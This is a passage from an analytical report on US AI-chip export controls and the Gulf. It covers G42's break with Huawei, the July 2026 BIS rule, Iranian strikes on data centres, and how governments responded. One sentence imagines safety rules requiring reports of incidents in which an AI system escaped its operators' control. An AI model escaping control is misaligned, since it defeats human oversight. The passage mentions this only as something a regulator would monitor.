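The UAE may also have offered security commitments. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS cited the UAE's export controls, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) mentions commitments to protect sensitive American technology. Neither law firm identifies a new commitment, and these may be the promises the UAE made in May 2025. If so, they support the view that the rule rewarded past conduct, but they do not answer the complaint that Washington asked for nothing more.

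The reward argument explains why the UAE deserved something, but not why the reward should have been this rule. Washington could have approved G42's chips quickly and in large numbers while keeping the security and reporting requirements from November 2025. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) says the rule ended a "mixed signal", in which the United States treated a close security partner on paper as a serious diversion risk. But a country can be both a close partner and a diversion risk. The UAE's fighting alongside the United States against Iran is good evidence of its position on Iran, but much weaker evidence about whether a customer of an Emirati data centre is acting for a Chinese company.

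In March 2026, Sacks called fears of diversion "bogus", arguing that Iran would probably not be bombing the UAE's data centres if they were serving China. But Iranian missiles also hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain, which suggests that Iran was attacking sites connected with the United States and its partners. Its choice of targets is almost no evidence of who rents the chips inside them.

Rewarding one partner can also cause trouble with others. The Center on Global Energy Policy warned in 2025 that sending so many chips to the Gulf could conflict with a legal requirement to preserve Israel's military advantage over its neighbours. Israel and Saudi Arabia may ask for the same terms as the UAE, and each time Washington grants them, it has less to offer the next country.

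Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become American and "mostly owned by U.S. investors". That would be the most valuable concession the United States could still receive, and larger than anything Lawfare proposed. BIS can insist on it because G42's approval expires in April 2027. The change in ownership would not affect Sheikh Tahnoon's Chinese investments outside G42 or the Abu Dhabi government's use of Chinese cloud services. The Emirati government's own access to chips has no expiry date, so BIS would have to change the rule to use that access as leverage.

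## The view of the Gulf governments

Emirati officials describe their turn to American technology as a free choice, while Saudi officials speak mostly of partnership. But in December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company could not work with both American and Chinese partners. Confino quotes him as saying "we are in a position where we have to make a choice". Xiao said that to go further with its American partners, G42 "simply cannot do much more" with its Chinese ones.

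### From a forced choice to a public commitment

Xiao said that G42 faced this choice "as a commercial company", which left the Emirati state free to continue its declared policy of dealing with everyone. During a period of tension between Washington and Russia, Anwar Gargash, the UAE president's diplomatic adviser, said his country had no interest in "choosing sides", according to TRENDS MENA's *UAE won’t choose sides between global powers, says Anwar Gargash*. He added that its main security relationship was "unequivocally with the United States", but that it would not depend on one or two countries for both its prosperity and its security. However, G42 was never fully separate from the state, because the UAE's national security adviser chairs the company.

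By 2026 Emirati diplomats were saying that their country had sided with the United States, at least on technology. "We are not hedging," the ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, told an AI conference there in May. The UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026) gives his full speech, in which he also calls the UAE "all in on American tech". In July the embassy's commercial attaché, Jawaher AlMheiri, said almost the same thing at a lunch in Washington, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Commercial Attaché Discusses A:5 Designation* (2026). The similar wording suggests a prepared line for American listeners, which is good evidence of what the UAE wants Washington to believe but weaker evidence of what its leaders think.

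Al Otaiba also presented the security terms as a joint project. He called the UAE's system for protecting advanced technology a "gold standard" with "active oversight by both governments". In the same speech, he listed membership of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI and its supply chains, among the UAE's own choices. When BIS eased its controls two months later, he said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2026) that the UAE had proved itself "one of the most steadfast US allies" under six presidents. On this account, the UAE earned its access over decades rather than by giving up Huawei.

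Saudi officials have made no comparable declaration. In May 2025 the communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, spoke of a "shared understanding" with the United States, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi-US strategic partnership in artificial intelligence highlighted* (2025). The clearest statement about choosing between the United States and China came a year earlier from Amit Midha, then head of Alat, a technology investment company backed with $100 billion from the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Midha told Bloomberg, in an interview republished by TIME, that American officials had so far asked only for separate manufacturing and supply chains. He said "we will divest" if Alat's Chinese partnerships became a problem for the United States.

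### What the two states hoped to gain

The Gulf governments' most immediate reason to accept the terms was that only the United States could supply enough advanced chips. Huawei had only a few thousand to offer the region in 2025. Gulf policymakers also preferred American technology and were frustrated when the 2023 controls held up major projects, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations. Chinese companies responded by offering AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. These offers gave the Gulf states an alternative for software and cloud services, but the states still needed American chips to build data centres on the scale they wanted.

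Both governments see such data centres as part of a post-oil economy. In his May speech, Otaiba said that less than a quarter of the UAE's GDP now depends on energy, and compared joining Pax Silica with leaving OPEC, the oil producers' group, after nearly 60 years. He said American technology could serve roughly half the world's population from Abu Dhabi. Speakers at a June dinner with executives from Core42 and MGX described a move from exporting oil to exporting "tokens and intelligence", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (2026). Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. The war has probably strengthened the case for this move, since Iran can stop tankers in the Strait of Hormuz more easily than data.

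The investment terms may have cost the Gulf states less than the announced sums suggest. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* warned in October 2025 that extra investment conditions would make expensive AI plans costlier. But it also noted that Gulf sovereign wealth funds were already major investors in American technology companies and wanted to invest more. Speakers at the Business Council's dinner said that by June 2026 the UAE and its partners had committed to build 5.7 GW of computing capacity in the United States. This exceeds the 5 GW planned for Abu Dhabi, so the UAE has nominally kept its promise to match that campus, and it will own assets in return.

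### The hope of protection

Gulf leaders may also have hoped that hosting American AI would give the United States a reason to defend them. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in a Semafor article published shortly before the war. On this argument, Iran might avoid attacking American property, or Washington might fight harder for countries that housed its companies' computers. Semafor called the argument untested and noted that Saudi Arabia's 2025 defence agreement with the United States arguably came from ordinary diplomatic lobbying, not investment pledges.

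On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon, and that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. The strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region offline. Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but losing two at once removes much of that protection. The strikes disrupted services including banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026).

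Just Security adds that Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening the Stargate UAE site, part of the Abu Dhabi campus. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Being American-owned did not protect these buildings from Iran and may have made them more attractive targets. But American ownership does not explain most of the attacks on the UAE. By mid-March Iran had launched about 2,000 missiles and drones at the country, and Gargash estimated that only 7 to 15 per cent of what they hit had even a remote connection to American interests. The strikes also hit airports, oil facilities and apartment blocks.

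It is harder to judge whether hosting American AI made the United States defend the Gulf more strongly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Anwar Gargash* (2026), held on 17 March, Gargash credited American equipment with much of the UAE's success in shooting down missiles and drones. But the Gulf states had bought American weapons and hosted American forces long before they planned large AI campuses, so the data centres may have made no difference. The United States and Israel had also started the war after several Gulf governments worked to prevent it. The UAE's most visible reward was easier access to chips after it supported the United States in the war, which is the reverse of the exchange Cook described.

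Gargash said Gulf governments had known for three or four years that the American role was not a "fully comprehensive defense", and that they saw the United States as a "major pillar" of their defence but not their only protection. He expected the relationship to grow stronger. By September he was emphasising self-reliance more. He told a forum in Abu Dhabi that a country that depends entirely on others "cannot always assume it will be their priority", according to Reuters' *UAE says its energy exports will not be 'held hostage'* (2026).

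Neutrality had not protected the Gulf either. Gargash described a "gentleman's agreement" under which Iran would leave the Gulf states alone and they would not let anyone use their territory or airspace to attack it. JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank that favours close US–Israeli military ties, argues that Iran's attacks ruined the UAE's strategy of keeping ties with every major power while committing to none. The UAE's dealings with China since then suggest that its leaders did not draw that conclusion.

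### Ties to China and Europe

On 13 April, less than four weeks before Otaiba said the UAE was not hedging, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi watched officials sign 24 agreements with China in Beijing. The National's *Sheikh Khaled witnesses 24 deals between UAE and China during official visit* (2026) puts UAE-China non-oil trade at $111.5 billion in 2025, up almost a quarter from 2024. AlMheiri put trade with the United States at a record $39 billion. Emirati investment funds also planned a new platform for investing in China, according to EnterpriseAM. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets With Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed* (2026), Xi named science and technology among the areas for closer cooperation on 14 April.

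Otaiba's claim can still be true if it covers only the technology in the UAE's most advanced data centres. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, describes Emirati strategy as a "split lens", in which the UAE looks to China for trade, investment and technology partnerships and to the United States for deterrence and maritime security. G42's choice moved one important part of the technology partnerships to the United States, but much of the rest of the relationship with China remained. Sheikh Tahnoon also kept his Chinese investments, which passed from G42 to another of his companies.

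The Chinese role in cloud services is better documented for businesses than for governments. Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai in October 2025, according to ECFR, and ByteDance was working on cloud infrastructure with a Saudi telecoms company in September 2026. In 2025, according to Lawfare, Huawei Cloud was helping the Saudi government build a data platform in Riyadh. It is unclear whether that work was still under way in late 2026, or whether Abu Dhabi's government still used Tencent's cloud then.

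Saudi Arabia has several links with Chinese AI companies. Saudi Aramco's venture arm invested in the developer Zhipu in 2024, though it may have sold its stake since. In September 2025, two months before the Commerce Department approved Humain's chips, Saudi Arabia signed preliminary agreements with several Chinese technology companies. ECFR reports that one of these, with Tsinghua Unigroup, covered semiconductors and AI for manufacturing. The turn to the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic model in September 2026 is the best recent evidence that Riyadh still wants Chinese AI. Political contact also continued, with the Saudi foreign minister visiting Beijing on 30 June, according to the NUS Middle East Institute's *The Gulf's China Conundrum*.

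Evidence about Huawei's role in Gulf telecoms is older. The Emirati operator e& signed its agreement with Huawei in February 2024. Two other operators have since announced work with European suppliers: Saudi Arabia's stc with Ericsson (Tanner, *Ericsson signs multi-year deal with stc to expand 5G network*) and the UAE's du with Nokia. Operators often buy from several suppliers, so these deals do not show that Huawei has lost its place. Telecoms equipment also stays in use for years, so Huawei's equipment probably remains in Gulf networks even where the company is winning less new business.

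European companies offer the Gulf states a way to depend less on the United States and China. MGX recently increased its investment in a Paris data centre project built around the French developer Mistral, and Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing company. Just Security interprets both investments as signs of interest in options outside the American and Chinese systems. Humain has also agreed to develop "sovereign AI" with Mistral, according to TelecomTV, alongside a partnership with Microsoft. These deals reduce dependence on the United States only to a limited extent, because European models usually need American chips too. The Italian supercomputer that G42 is backing, for example, will use Nvidia's Blackwell processors.

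### What their consent shows

The UAE and Saudi Arabia both accepted the conditions and praise the result, which American officials can cite in answer to some criticism. This answer has some weight because both are rich states with experienced negotiators, and they know their own interests better than outsiders do. But their agreement cannot show that a condition makes AI safer, because an accident or misuse could harm people far from the Gulf who had no part in the deal. Also, in both monarchies, only the rulers and the executives they appointed agreed to the conditions.

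A buyer with no alternative may also accept terms it thinks unfair, but its behaviour where it has a choice can help show what it believes. Both states could choose between American, European and Chinese suppliers for cloud services, AI models and telecoms equipment, and they kept working with Chinese companies in those markets. They would probably have been more cautious there if they had been persuaded that Chinese suppliers were a serious danger. They may have accepted the American argument only for data centres with the best chips, where a leak would do the most damage, but the simpler explanation is that Washington had less leverage in the other markets.

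Washington also helped create the Gulf states' lack of alternatives to American chips. Its controls extend to chips made in Taiwan, and Lawfare attributes China's limited chip production to American controls on chipmaking tools. A government that also restricts competing suppliers puts more pressure on a buyer than a company that only refuses to sell its own product. This falls short of coercion, since the controls on China had their own purpose and the Gulf states could have refused the American terms and kept their existing economies intact. But it weakens any claim that they chose those terms in an open market.

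The evidence suggests that the UAE accepted US conditions in 2023 because it had no alternative, but was closer to agreeing willingly by 2026. Xiao said in 2023 that G42 had to choose. The UAE has since negotiated much better terms, and Just Security, which criticises the July rule, calls it a "remarkable victory" for the UAE. The UAE also kept its commitments after a war it had tried to avoid. Its officials were less content in private. In April they reminded Washington that it had started the war and said they might have to use China's yuan for oil sales, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). The proposed sale of a majority of G42 will be a better test of how willing the UAE's rulers are.

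Saudi Arabia's consent looks more like a means to an end. Midha offered to divest if Washington objected, and Humain's chief executive promised to forgo Huawei equipment as a guarantee while he was seeking chips. Neither said that the American objections were right. Techreport, a technology site, mentions an unconfirmed Saudi proposal to keep Chinese and American chips in separate data centres, which would have let the kingdom buy both. Saudi Arabia is also not among the ten countries that Combs lists as signing November's declaration on protecting AI technology, although the UAE and Qatar signed it. Still, there is little sign that Riyadh resents the terms, perhaps because they have required so little of it. Humain had no Huawei equipment to remove, so its promise does not show whether the kingdom would accept a more demanding condition.

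## The view that alignment tests discredit the safety case

Other governments have watched Washington decide who in the Gulf may buy its chips, and critics fear that they are learning to distrust American talk of AI safety. The argument has four steps:

1. A safety control should bind by danger. It should restrict a reckless buyer and leave a careful one alone, whichever side each takes in foreign policy.
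2. American chip controls loosen when a buyer changes sides.
3. Officials in other countries therefore read safety language as cover for rivalry with China.
4. When someone later proposes a control that really is about safety, those officials will resist it.

Step 1 is about what "safety control" means, so no fact about the Gulf could refute it. Step 2 is a factual claim, though it also depends on what counts as danger. G42 changed sides when it dropped Huawei, but doing so may also have made diversion less likely. Steps 3 and 4 are also factual. Step 3 is about what foreign officials believe and why, and step 4 is a forecast. The argument depends most on these two, because if no foreign official cared how Washington chose its buyers, the controls might be mislabelled but would not discredit the safety case.

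*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a control that would pass the test in step 1. An international agency would certify how each country regulates its leading AI developers, and a country without a certificate could not import advanced chips. A neutral country with strict rules could therefore import chips that a close American ally with lax rules could not. But Belfield would build this system on the existing American export controls, so it might inherit their reputation.

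Few people have made the whole argument in public. Chinese officials, Western researchers and Southeast Asian politicians have made parts of it, usually out of concern about something other than safety.

### Beijing's complaint

When the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, China's commerce ministry objected that it would obstruct other countries' normal trade with China, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States "chooses to split the world into tiers" to keep its supremacy, admitting countries that are "close" and shutting out the rest. He also said the real purpose was to deny developing countries, including China, the right to make their own scientific progress. Both remarks appear in the transcript published by China's Ministry of Foreign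 Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025).

Guo raised the subject again in November 2026, after BIS issued its rule on remote access. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he also accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for applying American law to conduct in other countries.

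These statements show that Beijing publicly treats the controls as part of a rivalry, but not that it sees safety language as the cover for it. On both occasions Guo accused Washington of overstretching "the concept of national security". He did not mention the Diffusion Rule's arguments about accidents and misuse, even to call them insincere.

China was also much quieter about the Gulf deals, which favoured "close" countries more openly than the Diffusion Rule had. Just Security described China's public reaction in 2025 as "notably restrained", as it had been when G42 removed Huawei's equipment. Beijing may simply have wanted to protect its trade with the Gulf. Even so, its restraint suggests it objects more to being shut out than to Washington favouring its friends.

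China's own practice weakens its complaint about jurisdiction. Its commerce ministry has required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before shipping certain rare earths between two other countries. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* compares this to American controls on re-exports. Cabral's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) reports that Beijing drafted rules in October 2026 to expand its oversight of cross-border technology transfers and licensing. Guo could still be right about the tiers, but other governments have good reason to discount his indignation.

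### Researchers on loyalty, dependence and power

Tobias Feakin comes closest to stating step 2. In *Silicon Sandstorms*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he writes that access to American technology used to depend on shared values or similar regulation, and now depends on "strategic loyalty, and, often, the ability to pay". His main worry is that private deals between pairs of governments will replace common rules. That would also weaken safety controls, since a dangerous model can do harm far from the two countries that made the deal.

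*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) is more concerned with dependence. It compares the "sovereign AI" that companies sell to governments with twentieth-century oil concessions, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. It opens with a December 2025 statement by Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind the Pax Silica partnership, about ensuring that "aligned partners build the AI ecosystem of tomorrow". It also cites Filgueiras, who describes Latin America's pursuit of AI sovereignty as a game between dependence and decolonisation.

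This complaint would still apply even if BIS ignored foreign policy and judged every buyer only by how carefully it handled AI. A government in Latin America would still depend on a decision made in Washington, and might resent that just as much. The oil comparison gives some support to step 4, though. Producing states accepted the concessions when they were weak and later nationalised the industry, so their early acceptance was a poor guide to what they would do once they had a choice.

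Researchers who favour governing compute anticipated some of this. In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues warned that if governments gained more control over AI chips, companies and other powerful actors might try to use the power of the state for their own ends. They added in a footnote that existing compute providers did not seem to use their position for political purposes, "though perhaps they will in the future". They were thinking of companies, but in the Gulf the US government used the chips politically, with American companies as willing partners.

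Their paper also recommends that governments restrict compute in advance only where the harm could be too great to repair afterwards, and that they adopt safeguards such as public comment on new rules. Sastry and colleagues include national security risks among those that may justify early action, so keeping chips from the Chinese military could meet their standard. Rewarding a partner for its help in a war is much harder to justify by that standard. BIS also issued the July 2026 rule for the UAE without first seeking public comment.

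They describe a second way in which controls could undermine later ones. A country that cannot buy American chips has a stronger incentive to help build a supply chain without American parts, whatever it thinks of American motives. If it succeeds, Washington can no longer restrict its supply of chips, even for a good reason. China is the obvious example. Malaysia or Brazil could not build such a supply chain alone, but they might one day buy from China's.

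### What other governments did

Israel, India and Kazakhstan might all like terms as good as the UAE's, but clear official responses from them to the Gulf deals are hard to find. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the July 2026 rule as a reward for military help, which shows how an Israeli newspaper understood the rule but not what the Israeli government did. In 2025 Just Security described India as ambitious in AI but far behind the leaders. Neither that description nor the expectation that Israel would ask for the UAE's terms is evidence that either government sought a deal with Washington or rejected one.

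The evidence is much better on how Southeast Asian governments reacted to BIS's rule of November 2026. They were not responding to the Gulf deals themselves, but they dealt with the same agency and also depended on American chips, only four months after the UAE had won its exemption.

BIS said that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. The rule came days after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

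None of the four governments rejected the rule. Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country did not want to become a hub for moving American chips to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its likely effects. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks with no chips.

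Malaysia has said the most. Two days after BIS issued the rule, the Malaysian government announced that data centres would have to comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A minister said he would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government was also checking whether anyone had re-exported chips from Malaysia.

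Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said it was "fair" if Washington forbade an American company to export to China, and that Malaysia would observe such a ban "because that is the agreement you have with your company". But he said the ban would not stop Malaysia from working with Chinese companies. He added that foreign investors who wanted help to protect their supply chains would have to pay for it. Anwar made these remarks to the South China Morning Post, and The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026) relayed them on 24 November.

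Anwar repeated the distinction in parliament a week later. Malaysia would let the United States require that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, but would not accept a similar restriction on Chinese or other foreign companies. BIS's rule concerns advanced chips shipped into Malaysia, not chips made there, so Anwar may have been describing a separate trade negotiation. He accepted the terms because Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). By 6 December he had told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the impact of the terms, which could affect tens of thousands of jobs, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

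This is hedging, and Malaysia does it in AI governance too. It is one of seven Southeast Asian members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, but it has agreed to set up a "sovereign AI cloud" with the United States. Unlike Singapore and the Philippines, it has not joined Pax Silica, though Anwar is open to the idea, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *马来西亚总理* (2026).

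Some of what commentators predicted in 2025 has happened. Just Security suggested that Southeast Asian states might copy the Gulf by courting both Washington and Beijing, and warned that this could bring more American pressure to choose. It also suggested that Washington might impose licence requirements elsewhere to recreate the leverage it had in the Gulf. BIS has now imposed such requirements on four Southeast Asian countries, although it gave diversion as the reason. Malaysia's conduct fits the first prediction, but its position between China, its largest trading partner, and the United States, its third largest, probably explains more than the Gulf's example does.

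Feakin's forecast has less support so far. He thought that European and Indo-Pacific allies might resent Gulf states getting the best chips on easy terms while the allies themselves faced scrutiny. The November rule gave Singapore an obvious chance to complain, because it had joined Pax Silica and signed the same declaration on protecting AI technology as the UAE. In the statement that Ang quotes, Singapore defended its own record and did not mention the Gulf. It may have been more critical in private.

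### Compliance without legitimacy

A government complies with a rule by doing what it requires, and grants the rule legitimacy by accepting that the rule-maker had the right, or a good reason, to make it. The difference shows when compliance becomes burdensome or nobody is checking.

Anwar considers the November rule only partly legitimate. He accepts that Washington may instruct American companies but denies that it may instruct Chinese ones in Malaysia. He does not suggest that the rule makes AI safer. Kirida's comment seems more supportive, because she expressed an aim that Thailand shares. But a government can oppose smuggling without having any view on the dangers of AI, for example because a bad reputation would drive investors away. The Gulf states' acceptance, by comparison, came with large rewards.

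One reply to the critics is that most governments never believed the safety claim, so the Gulf deals could not have destroyed their trust in it. The dates partly support this. Guo made his speech about tiers four months before President Trump announced the deals, and BIS had justified its original 2022 controls by pointing to China's military. A critic could answer that Washington could have begun to persuade the sceptics by refusing even one friendly buyer because of how that buyer used AI, but instead gave them another reason to doubt the claim.

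This reply weakens step 3, because if officials distrusted American motives before the deals, the deals did not cause their distrust. But it does not make step 4 less likely, because a government that never believed in the safety rationale will be at least as hard to win over as one that stopped believing in it.

Defenders of the deals can also argue that the deals did not expose safety as a pretext, because American officials seldom claimed they were about safety. The Commerce Department gave other reasons for the November 2025 approvals and the July 2026 rule, and Helberg described Pax Silica as a matter of "economic security".

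Critics would respond that BIS gave safety reasons for restricting the same chips in January 2025, and that a foreign official need not care that the presidency changed hands a week later. The official may notice only that Washington mentioned accidents and misuse when it was limiting access and stopped when it was rewarding a partner. People who want compute controls for safety also link safety to the export controls. Belfield, for example, treats the controls as the foundation for a safety agreement.

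The defenders have the stronger argument, at least on the word "cover". A government that openly sells chips for influence and investment is not pretending to do something else, and its openness may even make safety arguments more credible when someone else uses them. Still, other states may have learned from the deals that Washington treats access to chips as something to trade. A later American proposal to restrict chips on safety grounds would have to overcome that belief.

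The last reply is that the distrust is real but doesn't matter, because states comply out of need for the chips. Malaysia has nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 to protect, and it told its operators to obey within two days. A future safety control could rely on the same dependence, whatever Anwar thought of American motives.

Critics reply that American leverage will shrink if Huawei or another supplier can offer enough chips, and that a government that had complied only because it needed American chips would then have no reason to continue. They also argue that safety controls would probably require more than import licences do. Someone has to inspect data centres, report accidents and investigate suspicious training runs, and a reluctant government can do all of this badly without openly refusing. The raid in Indonesia shows how much depends on local officials, because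 BIS could not have found those empty racks from Washington.

Yet Indonesia did carry out the raid and cooperate with the FBI, and no one has reported that it was persuaded that chip controls make AI safer. So far, the evidence favours the view that self-interest is enough to secure cooperation against smuggling. It is less clear whether self-interest would secure cooperation on safety, since a government that hopes to profit from a training run has more to lose by stopping it than by stopping a smuggler.

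China also provides evidence on step 4. If controls that people see as rivalry turn governments against safety rules, the effect should be strongest in the country the controls target. But Belfield found in September 2024, almost two years after the first controls on China, that Beijing had regulated generative AI and that a draft Chinese AI law based extra scrutiny on the amount of training compute. American policy had evidently not deterred everyone in China from using compute to manage risk. However, China would apply these rules to itself, and it might treat the same threshold quite differently if an American inspector enforced it.

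### Evidence that is missing

Nearly all the public evidence about what foreign officials believe comes from spokesmen and politicians, who say what suits their governments. Confidential surveys of officials in countries such as Malaysia, India and Kazakhstan would be more useful, especially if they had begun before May 2025 and been repeated since, but none seem to exist. Researchers could ask officials why they think the United States restricts chips. They could also describe the same inspection scheme to every official, telling some that Washington had proposed it and others that an international agency had, and see whether support differed. Another version could add that American laboratories would face the same inspections.

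Step 4 has not been tested directly either, because no government has yet offered other countries a chip control whose restrictions depend on danger and seen who refuses. Existing cooperation could provide a partial test. Singapore, for instance, helped the United States and others form an international network of AI safety institutes before Washington made its deals in the Gulf. If the critics are right, officials in countries that have since come under American chip restrictions should have become less willing to share test results or accept American proposals within the network. Its internal records might show whether they have.

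## Whether the conditions follow risk or loyalty

Supporters of the break with Huawei say Washington was managing a risk, while critics say it was testing loyalty. Each side could be right about some of the conditions. Evidence of a condition's purpose includes what it would prevent, the timing of Washington's decisions, and how Washington treats buyers elsewhere, especially in China.

"Safety regime" here means a set of controls that serves only the safety rationale.

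### What each condition would prevent

| Condition | Danger it addresses | Would a safety regime need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Huawei equipment | Chinese access to models, data and networks | Partly: it would need secure equipment from any supplier |
| Selling Chinese holdings | A motive to help Chinese companies; Gulf money for Chinese AI | No, though it might want to know about them |
| Screening customers | Diversion and misuse through rented chips | Yes, for customers of every nationality |
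| Reporting to BIS | Diversion or misuse that nobody notices | Yes, if the reports cover how customers use the chips |
| Site security | Theft of chips and model weights | Yes |
| Investment in the United States | None; it adds to American capacity | No |
| American ownership of G42 | Weak legal control over the company | No, though it could make enforcement easier |
| Support in the war with Iran | None connected with AI | No |

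Wartime support differs from the rest because there is no public evidence that Washington asked for it in exchange for chips. BIS afterwards cited this support as a reason for the July 2026 rule.

The public knows least about the conditions that a safety regime would need. The US Commerce Department called its security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain "rigorous" but did not list them, whereas both governments advertised the investments. This difference does not show that officials cared more about investment, because politicians like to announce large sums and publishing a data centre's defences could help an attacker. A count of the public conditions would therefore understate the security terms.

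The restriction on Huawei is the hardest to classify. Safety rules would cover a supplier that could copy model weights, but they would apply equally to a careless American supplier. The US government named a Chinese company and set no public standard for equipment from other countries, which fits the national-security rationale better than the safety one.

### Terms missing from the public texts

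Even well-guarded chips can be used to train unsafe models. A safety regime would therefore probably also require operators to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It might require them to report serious incidents, including any in which an AI system escaped their control. It would probably limit surveillance and some military uses.

None of these terms appears in the Commerce Department's November 2025 statement or in the July 2026 rule. In the Federal Register, BIS approved the Emirati armed forces as buyers and wrote that the new licence exception would "better equip the UAE defense establishment to support U.S. interests". The exception also covers goods that BIS controls for "crime control" reasons, including some police equipment. Feakin warned in his 2025 commentary for RUSI that Gulf owners could use the chips for surveillance, military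 AI and influence operations, and that no international rules existed to stop them.

The closest thing to a limit on surveillance is the clause Microsoft reportedly put in its agreement with G42. The clause is a promise between two companies, and it is unclear whether the US government could enforce it.

The confidential licences of November 2025 may contain any of these requirements, but approved buyers have not needed licences since July 2026. The two governments' unpublished agreement of May 2025 could still contain such requirements.

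The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule came somewhat closer to a safety regime. It included the control on model weights, which BIS formally removed in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster note. It also allowed data-centre operators more chips if they had better security. Companies from any country not under a US arms embargo could use that route, according to the legal summary *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The baseline security obligations would have begun on 15 January 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). A Saudi company could have applied without its government signing a partnership with Washington, although BIS would have asked about its dealings with countries such as China.

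### When access widened

G42's removal of Huawei equipment pleased American officials and probably improved the company's security, so either loyalty or reduced risk could explain Washington's support for Microsoft's 2024 investment in the company.

The November 2025 approvals look more like risk management, because the Commerce Department limited the number of chips and promised to monitor compliance. But it gave G42 and Humain the same limit of 35,000 chips, although G42 had a long history with Chinese suppliers and Humain was six months old. Separate risk assessments of such different companies would be unlikely to produce the same limit.

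In July 2026, BIS removed both the limit on G42's purchases and the licence requirement. This is the clearest case of access widening because relations had improved. If better security had been the reason, BIS could have raised the limit and kept the terms that had produced the improvement. Officials also had little experience of how G42 handled the chips, because it had received only a first batch.

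One possible improvement was the "Assurance Compute Framework" for protecting American chips, which G42 announced in February 2026 as part of the State Department's Pax Silica partnership. Senate Banking Democrats object that this could let G42 help set the standards for its own purchases. BIS did not mention the framework in the July rule. It did cite the UAE's export controls, but Freifeld reports that the UAE would be the only country in its new group outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments agree on which sensitive goods to control.

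Emirati officials had pointed to India, which gained better trade terms after becoming a major US defence partner in 2016, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Jerusalem Post. But India had joined three of the four main export control regimes before BIS moved it to group A:5 in 2018. In the same report, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said the UAE's partnership over Iran did not necessarily show that it could keep a data centre secure.

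The July rule also left a gap that is hard to explain if BIS was mainly worried about risk. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The licence terms that had restricted G42's Chinese customers lapsed in July. For the next four months, until the remote-access rule took effect, no published US rule generally barred G42 from renting its new chips to Chinese companies, though BIS could still restrict some uses, such as weapons development.

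The November 2026 rule is better evidence that risk matters. BIS required licences for chips going to Singapore because of the danger of diversion, even though Singapore is a member of Pax Silica and would have been spared if only loyalty mattered. But BIS exempted American-headquartered buyers there, and it based the remote-access limits on where a customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese laboratory faces the same limit however careful it is. BIS's stated aim was to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

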